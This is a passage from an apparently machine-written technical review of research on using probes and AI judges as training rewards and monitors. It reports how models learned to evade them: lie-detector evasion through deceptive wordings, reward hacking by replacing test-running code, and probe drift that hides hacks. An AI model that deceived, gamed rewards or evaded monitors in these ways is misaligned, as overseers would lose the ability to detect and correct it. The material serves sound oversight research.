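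But this test compares two sources of activations, not the probe's usefulness before and after training. The other results are less encouraging on that point. Best-of-32 raised the success rate by 13.6 points before training (from 17.1% to 30.7%), but by only 3.1 points after it (from 52.2% to 55.3%). Part of the earlier gain came from the majority vote, though the probe still beat written grades by nine points under the same vote. Training may have made the 32 responses so similar that selecting among them made little difference. Or the remaining bad responses may be the ones the probe scores highly, as selection theory would predict. Measuring the reward probes' AUROC on the trained model's corrections would show which explanation is right.

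As in the best-of-n experiment, Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the evaluation would not reveal a blind spot in Gemini's grading. With 12 million scored responses, training has far more opportunity than best-of-n to exploit a small blind spot.

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tested whether a reward probe still detected its target after training. Their probe detects padding, which is reasoning a model writes after it could already have given the right answer. The probe scored each answer by reading a frozen copy of the model, and training ignored answers that scored too high for padding. On programming problems, the probe flagged 26.7% of answers from a model trained without this filter and 7.6% from the model trained with it. GPT-4.1, which never saw the probe's scores, judged 49% of the unfiltered model's answers and 73% of the filtered model's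 answers to be free of padding. The filtered model solved 24 of 131 problems and the unfiltered model solved 28, a difference well within chance.

Parekh and Goyal then relabelled answers without using the probe and found that the probe's AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training. This is direct evidence that a probe can stay accurate after being used as a reward, but it is weaker than it looks because the same probe scored 0.928 on held-out data when first fitted. The later test examples must have been easier to classify, and a probe can stay perfect on easy cases while getting worse on hard ones.

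### When an undetected lie pays better than the truth

Neither of these two experiments used a reward designed to favour errors that the probe missed. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied the harder case in which an undetected lie earns more than the truth. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one question, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

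The lie detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It reads the original model's activations both when it helps label the data and when the researchers evaluate the trained model, so this probe also reads a fixed model. The detector affects training only through the labels. Simulated raters valued a truthful reply at 1, a lie the detector missed at 2 and a lie it caught at −1, and their preferences between replies became the training data.

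Cundy and Gleave compared two algorithms, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and a reward model, trained on the preferences, scores them. In DPO, the model learns directly from the existing pairs and writes nothing during training. The table describes three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Algorithm | Detector's recall during labelling | Replies that were lies | Detector's scores afterwards |
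|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Much like those of truthful replies |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Nearly all below the alarm threshold, many well above truthful replies |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Raised, though most replies were truthful |

The original model lied in 22% of its replies. With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly with recall, and the trained models lied more than 85% of the time when recall was below about 70%. If the detector caught a share R of lies regardless of wording, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − R) − R = 2 − 3R, which is less than the reward of 1 for a truthful reply whenever R exceeds one-third. For lying to be the better strategy at a recall of 60%, the models must have learned wordings that the detector missed. Since the detector read a frozen model, they did this entirely through the text.

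Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall, probably because DPO gives a model no feedback on its own wordings. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, set by β, also reduced lying. At a recall of about 70%, raising β brought lying under GRPO close to zero, while values below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies. At a recall of about 90%, β mattered much less. β can have such a large effect because an undetected lie earns one point more than a truthful reply, which in the formula for the ideal trained model multiplies the lie's odds relative to that reply by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at the default β of 0.1.

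The reward model's limitations also offered some protection. A detector with high recall leaves few undetected lies in the data, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn what they look like. When Cundy and Gleave used a more capable reward model, the detector needed a higher recall before GRPO produced honest models. A developer who uses a probe's score directly as the reward doesn't have this protection, so a recall of 70% may not be enough.

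The detector failed as a monitor at its original threshold on the model that lied 93% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many of those lies but also raised more false alarms, so evasion had not removed all the information from the score. The honest GRPO model's eight remaining lies are too few to judge the detector on that model. GPT-4o decided which replies were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so some of those eight may not have been lies.

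### Rewards for writing tasks and meeting rubrics

Two 2026 studies used frozen readers for other purposes, and both found signs of reward gaming. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write exercises for another model. For mathematics and coding, an exercise counts as useful if the other model solves it in one to three of eight attempts. A probe predicted from the text whether an exercise would be useful, so the attempts didn't have to be run during training.

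The probes were weak, with balanced accuracies of 59% to 66% (the average of the accuracy on useful and on useless exercises). Yet training on them raised the share of useful coding exercises, as measured by real attempts, from 10.1% to 20.0%. Training on real attempts raised it only to 14.0% and used more than twice as many real attempts. On software projects the generator had not seen in training, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, although this was a single run.

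The generator's coding exercises also became less varied. About 74% were about sorting, compared with 32% before. On the software projects used in training, the share of exercises that the other model never solved rose from 17% to 55%, so the probe seems to have rewarded difficulty more than the right level of difficulty. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the share of sorting exercises only to 69%. A second probe trained partly on the first one's mistakes brought that share back to 32% in one run, in which 15.3% of exercises were useful.

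In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model's science answers for meeting a list of criteria. A linear probe on a separate, frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters estimated whether an answer met each criterion. Training raised the average score from 0.232 to 0.643, as graded by GPT-4o, which had also labelled the probe's training data. In 100 blind comparisons, members of the research team preferred the trained model's answer 72 times and the original model's 6 times.

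A probe on a larger, 8-billion-parameter reader was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but training with it produced a worse model, which scored 0.506. In a sample of 32 answers from late in that training run, the probe's average score was 1.000, with almost no variation between answers to the same question. One answer from the trained model was partly made up of repeated formatting fragments, and GPT-4o scored it zero. A probe that gives nearly every answer the top score can no longer guide training or identify bad answers.

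## Training on a probe that reads the model being trained

Using a frozen copy makes training take more compute, because a second model has to process every text. A developer can avoid this by applying the probe to the activations that the trained model computes anyway, which Wong and colleagues consider the most realistic arrangement for large-scale reinforcement learning. But then every update to the weights can change the probe's score for the same text. How much the score changes, and whether the probe can still find errors, depends largely on how the developer uses the probe.

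### Two ways to raise an average score

Let θ stand for the model's weights, π(τ) for the probability that the model writes text τ, and z(τ) for the probe's score of that text, where a higher score is better. The average score is

J(θ) = Σ π(τ) z(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives

∇J = Σ z(τ) ∇π(τ) + Σ π(τ) ∇z(τ)

Since ∇π(τ) = π(τ) ∇log π(τ), each sum is an average over the texts the model writes:

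∇J = E[ z(τ) ∇log π(τ) ] + E[ ∇z(τ) ]

This is the two-part formula from Goodfire's researchers. In *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter and Bartlett (2011) write that the method behind the left-hand term seems to date from the 1960s, and that the right-hand term appears whenever the reward depends on the parameters.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and the probe scores the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.2, for an average of 0.62. Training can raise the average to 0.9 by changing the model's outputs so that it always answers correctly. It can also reach 0.9 by changing the activations so that the wrong answer scores 0.9 too. The model is then still wrong 40% of the time, and the probe can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

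The gradient of a linear probe's raw score, w·h + b, with respect to the activation h is w for every text. The right-hand term therefore pushes the activations of correct and incorrect answers in the same direction, along w, much as steering does, and carries no information about which answers are correct.

Policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, follow only the left-hand term, even if the probe reads the live model, because they treat the probe's score as a constant. Letting gradients pass through the score adds the right-hand term, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) uses a single probe both ways at once, as a penalty on the reward and as a term that acts on the activations. It warns that equal coefficients don't guarantee equal pressure on the model, which makes the two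 methods hard to compare fairly.

Fel and colleagues compared training with and without gradients passing through the probe's score. Without them, the original probe stayed largely reliable. In their experiments on reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended), letting gradients through substantially damaged the original probe even when the hacking stopped, although a newly fitted linear probe could still detect hacks.

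### Drift without a gradient through the score

Removing the right-hand term doesn't hold the activations still, because the weights that determine which text the model writes also produce the activations. Let A(τ) be the amount by which a text's reward exceeds the average for its prompt, and η the size of the update. Policy-gradient training changes the weights by η E[ A(τ) ∇log π(τ) ]. To a first approximation, the score of some other, fixed text τ′ then changes by

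Δz(τ′) ≈ η E[ A(τ) ∇z(τ′)·∇log π(τ) ]

The dot product measures the overlap between the weight changes that make τ more likely and those that raise the score of τ′. It would be zero if the two sets of changes involved separate weights, but a language model processes every text with the same weights.

The changes can be haphazard, or they can have a consistent direction. Suppose an internal feature makes a well-scoring phrasing more likely and also happens to move the activation along the probe's weights. Training that reinforces the phrasing will strengthen the feature, so texts without the phrasing will also score better.

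Ordinary reinforcement learning may shift the activations very little. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary check on models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original models, and a probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. The paper draws no conclusions from this, because a probe's performance on a barely changed model doesn't show whether it would survive a larger change. The training also didn't use a probe's score. Models can learn to evade a probe when researchers reward them specifically for doing so. The result is harder to predict when a model's reward comes mainly from a task, with a penalty when the probe raises an alarm.

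### Penalties in a flawed coding task

Wong and colleagues studied that case with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three settings where the reward has a flaw.

| Setting | What earns reward | What the flaw encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Passing the tests | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a physician's answer, or for half as much, with a patient's mistaken guess | Agreeing with the patient |
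| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counting double | Adding false details |

Each experiment ran ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. At every step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, and training lasted 400 steps, or 200 for the biographies. The model wrote no chain of thought.

Most of the experiments concern coding. In these, the probe was a small attention-based network fitted to data from other tasks, and it read layer 22 of the model being trained. A high score means the answer looks like a hack. Before the model's training began, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on coding answers. At the chosen threshold, it caught 51% of hacks and flagged about 10% of other answers. During training, a correct solution earned 3 points and a flagged answer lost 3.

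Without a monitor, every run ended in reward hacking. With the probe's penalty, most runs still did, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

To find out why, Wong and colleagues scored the same answers on the original model's activations and on the trained model's, and called the difference representation drift. In all the runs with a probe penalty, the wording changed first. Hacks that the probe would have missed on the original model's activations became common, and the activations shifted only after hacking dominated. The final drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to −0.12. Someone who tested only the finished model would see both effects together and could easily attribute the whole failure to the shift in activations.

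We would expect this order from the left-hand term, because it rewards differences between texts directly, while changes in the activations build up only over many updates.

The drift was also fairly local. Wong and colleagues had fitted separate probes at five of the model's 36 layers. After they trained the model against the probe at layer 22, scores fell sharply at that layer and somewhat at layer 18, didn't change at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A general disturbance of the model would probably have affected more layers. A probe at another layer might therefore have kept working, though it would still have been applied to the changed wording.

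### Drift in runs that looked successful

The researchers then fitted a probe to coding answers from three of the unmonitored runs. These answers included many actual hacks, and the probe's AUROC was 0.98. When they repeated those three runs with this probe as the penalty, hacking did not take hold and the drift was zero. With seven new orderings of the data, the probe again suppressed hacking, but the drift averaged −0.32, at least as large as in the runs that had failed.

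In one run with the first probe, training made the probe a weaker monitor. The threshold was low, so the probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start. No hacks appeared during the run, so every alarm was false. By step 400 the alarms had almost stopped, and the drift had reached about −0.2. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on stored hacks from other runs. It caught 89% of them on the original model's activations and 48% on the trained model's.

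The developer could not have noticed the problem from that run's outputs. The penalty had discouraged harmless answers, and as training lowered their probe scores, the scores of real hacks fell too. If the model had later started hacking, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

The loss may be less serious than it looks from the recall figures. If scores are normally distributed, a fall in recall from 89% to 48% means that the hacks' scores dropped by 1.28 standard deviations. If all other answers' scores dropped equally far, as under uniform steering, a lower threshold would restore the recall. If the hacks' scores dropped further than the rest, AUROC fell as well. We can't tell which happened from recall at one threshold. The difference between a uniform drop and a larger drop for hacks may also explain why Fel and colleagues' probe stayed largely reliable as a reward while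 Wong and colleagues' scores drifted.

| Use of the probe in coding | Average drift | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, probe from other tasks | −0.24 | Most runs |
| Penalty, probe from coding, original data order | 0.00 | None |
| Penalty, probe from coding, new data order | −0.32 | Suppressed |
| Penalty, probe from other tasks, low threshold (one run) | About −0.2 | None |
| Flagged answers dropped, probe from other tasks | None | Some runs |

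### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at preserving performance.

The rewards help to explain this. Code that runs earns 0.5 points and passing the tests earns 3, so an unflagged hack earns 3.5. The model solved about 35% of problems honestly when hacking broke out, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average. With R for the share of hacks flagged and F for the share of honest attempts flagged, the average rewards after penalties are

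hack: 3.5 − 3R

honest attempt: 1.55 − 3F

The table applies these formulas to two simulated monitors and two real ones, the probe and a language model judge (Qwen3 235B). The figures for the real monitors use their error rates before training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Reward for a hack | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
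| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Honest work earns more reward than hacking only with the 90% monitor. Part of that monitor's advantage comes from catching more hacks than the judge or the probe, rather than from randomness, so the 70% monitor is a more useful comparison. On these figures, hacking earns more than twice as much reward as honest work with the 70% monitor, but almost the same amount as honest work with the judge. If the judge's error rates had stayed constant, it should have done clearly better than the 70% monitor, but it did no better.

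They changed because a real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of ordinary hacks but never flags a rare kind that makes up 5% of all hacks, so its recall is 90%. An ordinary hack earns 0.65 points, well below what an honest attempt earns, but the rare kind earns 3.5. Training makes the rare kind more common until it accounts for nearly all the hacks, and recall falls towards zero.

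If a monitor's errors are random, every hack has the same chance of going unflagged, whatever its wording, so no change in wording raises the average reward. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its value during training unless the developer also knows how its errors cluster.

The formulas also suggest that raising the expected reward for honest work would help. If the model solved 60% of problems, a monitor with random errors would need an accuracy above 70% to make honesty the better choice, compared with 82.5% if the model solved 35%. Wong and colleagues did find less hacking on easier problems. Without any monitor, the model hacked in 60% of runs on the easiest set and in all runs on the hardest, and doubling the training length barely changed that.

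### Dropping flagged answers

A developer can also leave flagged answers out of the update instead of penalizing them. In the runs with a probe, this prevented drift completely. Under a penalty, an answer just below the threshold receives 3 points more than one just above it, so training reinforces whatever moves answers below the threshold. When flagged answers are left out, the probe's score doesn't affect the reward for the rest.

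It did not prevent all the hacking. Hacks that the probe missed still earned full reward, and training made them more common. The models in these runs learned to hack without any drift, so the penalty probably caused the drift in the other runs, not learning to hack. Dropping answers that judges flagged brought no benefit.

Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every hack from training, the model ended up hacking in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution stayed in and earned full reward, so the habit of replacing the tests spread. A penalty would have discouraged the hacks, whereas dropping them only kept them from contributing to training.

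To compare different strengths of intervention, Wong and colleagues divided the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Runs with a higher ratio hacked less (r = −0.65) but had more negative drift (r = −0.24). The second correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in drift. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that were hardly ever correct. Drift averaged −0.62 in the collapsed runs that used a probe. Overall, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed.

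### Judges that took no part in training

A developer might try to catch missed hacks with a second monitor that did not influence the model. Wong and colleagues tested this with judges. In three runs where the Qwen3 judge penalized the model, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Three other judges that had not scored these models during training then assessed the same answers.

| Judge | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
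|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, used in training | −43 points | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −34 points | −50 to −19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −33 points | −51 to −14 |
| GLM 5.1 | −30 points | −48 to −12 |

The held-out judges lost between 70% and 79% as much accuracy as the one used in training, so most of the damage was not specific to that judge. All four judges read the same text and used the same prompt, so they are likely to share mistakes, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might do better. The intervals are also wide because there were only three runs. The result doesn't carry over directly to held-out probes, which read activations and can be more varied. But activations also depend on the text, and probing a different layer won't help if the new wording produces the activations of an honest answer.

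A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would hold up during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 both started at about 85% accuracy, but models trained with GLM as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen3. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 but made GLM worse.

### Medical answers and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two settings. They lowered the alarm thresholds, replaced the hardest training prompts with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. When the monitor was a probe, they also dropped flagged answers instead of penalizing them.

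In medical chat, the original probe penalty had not helped. The revised version cut the rate of agreeing with mistaken patients by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flaw, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The probe was poor, with an AUROC of 0.65, and at its new threshold it caught 75% of bad answers but also flagged 48% of acceptable ones. Dropping that many answers wastes computation but apparently does little harm.

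The probe failed on the biographies, which are closer to the ordinary use of a probe for factual errors. It was trained with Obeso and colleagues' data on invented entities. The table gives the average share of claims that a checker could confirm from the start of the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Model | Claims confirmed |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23% |
| Trained without the flaw | 49% |
| Trained with the flaw, no monitor | 11% |
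| With the flaw and the improved probe | 11% |
| With the flaw and the improved judge | 32% |

The improved probe reduced the rate of reward hacking by only 9 points, compared with 86.2 points for the improved judge. The probe was weak from the start, with an AUROC of 0.68. On test biographies written before monitored training, it caught 68% of hacks and flagged 32% of other answers. It caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, so if its false-alarm rate stayed the same, its flags no longer helped identify hacks. Prasad and colleagues' much better probes, which read a frozen model, reduced false claims, so the biography result mainly shows that a weak probe does little to deter mistakes when the rest of the reward favours them.

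### A shared reader compared with a frozen one

Wong and colleagues had no matching runs with a frozen reader. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, made that comparison with models that can both create images and judge whether an image fits its prompt. The reward was the model's raw score for the word "Yes" when asked whether the image fits. A language model computes such a score as a weighted sum of its final activation, so this judge resembles a linear probe.

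In half of the runs, the judge used the weights being trained, and in the other half it used the original weights. Both sets of runs trained the same generator parameters, and no gradient passed through the judge's score. Before training, Chen and Pan set aside 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad image in the model's internal format. Throughout training, they checked how well the judge could tell the two images apart.

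| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUROC on the fixed images, before | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Judge's AUROC on the fixed images, after | 0.812 | 0.630 |
| Change in GenEval, a test of fit to the prompt | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |

The shared judge got worse in all five runs, with final values between 0.610 and 0.669. This is direct evidence that the left-hand term alone can damage a reader's ranking as well as shift its scores. Sharing weights doesn't always have this effect. When the reward was instead the model's accuracy at removing noise from its own images, runs with shared and frozen judges ended up about the same.

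Most of the loss in image quality also occurred with the frozen judge. Its AUROC on the fixed images could not change, because neither the images nor its weights did, but it became bad at scoring the images the generator was now producing. The rank correlation between its scores and those of three outside image-scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The outside models also make mistakes, but hardly enough to explain so large a fall. A developer who checks a frozen probe only on stored outputs could likewise miss a decline in its accuracy on new ones.

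Chen and Pan also let the judge share the generator's weights for the first 250 steps and then froze the judge. Sharing had widened the gap between the judge's scores and the outside models' scores. Freezing the judge removed 89% of that increase, but image quality still declined.

### One probe as selector and as reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student course project at Stanford, used one probe for both purposes. It tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on puzzles that ask for an equation with given numbers and a given result, which a program can check exactly. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.98, and choosing the answer it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

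They then made the probe's score the only reward for 100 steps. The probe read a copy of the model reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round, so the design falls between a frozen reader and a live one. The average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the exact checker's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32 and accuracy on held-out puzzles fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. A second run, started from an earlier version of the model, collapsed faster. In that run, stylistic features that had correlated with correctness (r = 0.32) became universal in the model's answers, and the correlation dropped to 0.03.

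The probe's score averaged 0.99, which made it useless as a probability. The project covers one task and one run per starting point, and the reward consisted only of the probe's score and a weak penalty for moving away from the original model. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the exact checker's, the reward for a wrong answer was at most 0.1 and the collapse did not occur. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone, but the difference was not significant when they counted one answer per puzzle. A developer who has an exact checker has little need to use a probe as a reward.

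## Whether new labels, recalibration or a second probe restore trust

A developer who has optimized outputs against a probe can label a sample of the results, recalibrate the probe's scores, or add another probe. The developer needs labels to find out what has gone wrong, but labeling alone doesn't fix it. Recalibration corrects thresholds that are now too high or too low and scores that are no longer accurate as probabilities. If the probe can no longer distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, the developer needs a different detector.

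### How many outputs to label

Suppose the developer draws n outputs at random from those the probe passed, checks them all and finds no errors. Medical researchers meet the same situation when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact upper limit on the true rate. With an error rate of π, a sample contains no errors with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

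upper limit at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Checking a random sample of outputs that passed the probe gives an upper limit on the error rate among all passed outputs. If the sample contains no errors, the one-sided 95% confidence limit is 4.9% for 60 outputs, 1.0% for 299 and 0.1% for 2,995.

A good system can easily fail this audit. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. An audit that allows a few errors needs more labels but fails good systems less often.

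| Errors allowed | Outputs to label for a 1% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The developer has to choose a row before starting. Someone who labels 299 outputs, finds one error and carries on to 473 gets two chances to pass. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

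The limit covers only errors that the labellers notice. Obeso and colleagues' labelling pipeline missed about a fifth of planted errors, so with labels of that quality, a 1% limit on noticed errors amounts to a limit of about 1.2% on all errors. The pipeline would also wrongly flag about 47 of 300 correct entities, and a person would have to check each flag.

A sample with no errors suggests that errors are rare, but it can't show whether the probe would catch those that remain. If 1% of outputs still contain errors, finding 40 of them takes about 4,000 labels, and the resulting estimate of the probe's recall is still uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

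### Labelling outputs the probe passed

Reviewers mostly check outputs that raise an alarm, which makes a monitor look better than it is. In medicine this is called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). Of 500 patients scanned for cancer, 100 have abnormal scans. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

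The scan caught 50 of the 55 cancers found by biopsy, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had biopsies, so the five cancers found among them represent about 50 cancers. The 50 found after abnormal scans represent about 67. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction is fragile because it multiplies a few cases by a large factor. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 87%; with none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a test with a true AUROC of 0.75 on 5,000 patients, about 10% of whom had the definitive check. Across five repetitions, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85.

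The same correction works for a probe. If it flags N_f outputs and passes N_p, and labelled samples show error rates of e_f and e_p in the two groups, then

recall = N_f e_f / (N_f e_f + N_p e_p)

In the earlier filtering example, the probe flags 240 outputs, 160 of them wrong, and passes 760, 40 of them wrong. Its recall is 80%. A developer who labels 100 of the passed outputs should find about five errors, but could easily find three or eight. The developer would then estimate recall at 88% or 72%, respectively.

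Labelling a random share of outputs before the filter acts avoids the bias, because every output is equally likely to be checked, whatever its score. It also provides a comparison group, which matters if the system acts on the alarms. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. When doctors see a warning and treat the patient, the blood pressure stays up and the warning looks like a mistake, so more effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate.

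A probe that triggers corrections has the same problem. Suppose the probe flags 240 outputs, of which 160 are wrong, and the system corrects 120 of those. If the developer labels only the corrected versions, the probe's precision appears to be 40 out of 240, or 17%, although it was 67% on the text the probe read. Refitting the probe to those labels would train it to score suspicious text as usually fine. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* points out that a model can stay accurate after deployment while its use does harm, so stable accuracy doesn't prove a benefit.

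With best-of-n, the comparison group can be one randomly chosen candidate for each prompt. With steering or training, it can be the unsteered or original model's answers to some of the same prompts. The developer can label these outputs without showing them to users.

### When labels go out of date

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. Labels on optimized outputs also go out of date when the optimization changes, though some remain usable. If the developer makes the filter stricter, the outputs that now pass are a subset of those that passed before, so their labels still apply. But a looser filter lets through outputs that nobody has labelled.

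Changing n in best-of-n changes which answers win, so the developer needs new labels unless the labelled set already includes every candidate.

Changing a model can affect a probe even if nobody has optimized against the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and applied the unchanged probes, which gave 2,520 comparisons across layers and repetitions.

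| Type of update | Median change in AUROC | Share of probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights at lower precision | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | −0.04 | 43% |
| The same, on a model stored at lower precision | −0.06 | 54% |

After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 8% of those for requests the model should refuse. AUROC can understate the practical loss. For the harmful-request probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median fall in recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points. Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning, which seems a reasonable minimum for a developer who has also trained on the probe's score.

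### Refitting the score where the system uses it

Recalibration means fitting a function that converts the probe's scores into accurate probabilities. The choice of labelled outputs matters more than the choice of function. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Lost in the Funnel*, using Microsoft's search advertising system. A model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search, several filters remove ads, and the remaining ads enter an auction that uses the estimate.

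In the two regions tested, the estimates were off by an average of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points at the model's output. By the time the ads reached the auction, the average error was 7.8 to 8.1 points, four to five times as large, though the model had not changed. The researchers then fitted a new conversion to about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filters. In a 20-day randomized test, the new conversion cut the error by 60% in one region and 71% in the other.

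Selection that uses only the score leaves a calibrated score calibrated, as with the simple filter discussed earlier. Microsoft's filters used other information too. Let Y be 1 for a relevant ad and 0 for an irrelevant one, let S be a calibrated score, and let A be 1 if the ad survives. Then

average of Y − S among survivors with score S = Cov(Y, A | S) / P(A = 1 | S)

The gap is zero if, among ads with the same score, survival is unrelated to relevance. Suppose 1,000 ads have a score of 0.10 and 100 of them are relevant, so the score is right. If a filter keeps 200 of them, including 40 relevant ones, the true rate among the survivors is 0.20. Microsoft's filters had the opposite effect, leaving ads that were less relevant than their scores implied.

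The formula applies beyond advertising auctions, including to language models. It applies when a second model ranks the outputs that a probe has passed, or when a majority vote decides which of those outputs to consider. It also applies to best-of-n over a mixture of prompts, because whether an answer wins depends on the scores of the other answers, which carry information about how hard the prompt is.

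Recalibrating a predictor can change which items are selected, which can make the new calibration wrong. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, give an example with two ads that have the same raw score. The first is clicked 70% of the time and its advertiser bids 4 per click. The second is clicked 10% of the time and its advertiser bids 2. The system shows an ad if its bid multiplied by the predicted click rate is at least 1. If the prediction is 0.7, the system shows both ads and their average click rate is 0.4. If the prediction is 0.4, it shows only the first ad and the click rate is 0.7. Refitting the prediction to the observed click rate therefore makes it alternate between 0.7 and 0.4 indefinitely.

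The cycle arises because the bids contain information about click rates that the score lacks. A developer who requires more certainty for medical answers than for trivia could have the same problem. Fitting a separate conversion for each subject and rechecking the calibration after each refit would both help.

### Where recalibration stops working

Recalibration normally preserves the order of the scores, so it can't raise a probe's AUROC. If right and wrong outputs have the same distribution of scores after training, the best recalibration assigns every output the overall error rate as its probability of being wrong. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide which outputs to check.

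The earlier example with easy and hard prompts shows a milder version of the problem. Refitting the score on the answers returned after eight draws would correct the estimated accuracy of passing answers from 82% to 67%. But passing answers would still be right 98% of the time on easy prompts and a third of the time on hard ones, and the refitted score couldn't separate the two groups.

Recalibration works well when training or steering has shifted all the scores by about the same amount. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fine-tuning against a fixed probe reduced the probe penalty in the loss to zero but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. Average scores fell for both harmful and harmless texts, and the harmful average dropped below the alarm threshold. The scores still separated the two groups, so a new threshold would have recovered much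 of the monitor's value.

### Held-out and retrained probes in a test on toxicity

Wehner and Fritz tested whether a second probe could replace one that had been used in training. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier labelled the replies as toxic or not. They trained each linear probe on 500 replies, using the average activation at one layer as input.

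The researchers trained the model in two ways. With DPO, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments and learned to prefer the reply the probe rated least toxic over the one it rated most toxic. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while the probe's score was added to the loss as a penalty, so gradients passed through the probe. The researchers held out two other probes, fitted to different data, from training. After training, they fitted two more probes to the trained model's activations.

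| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
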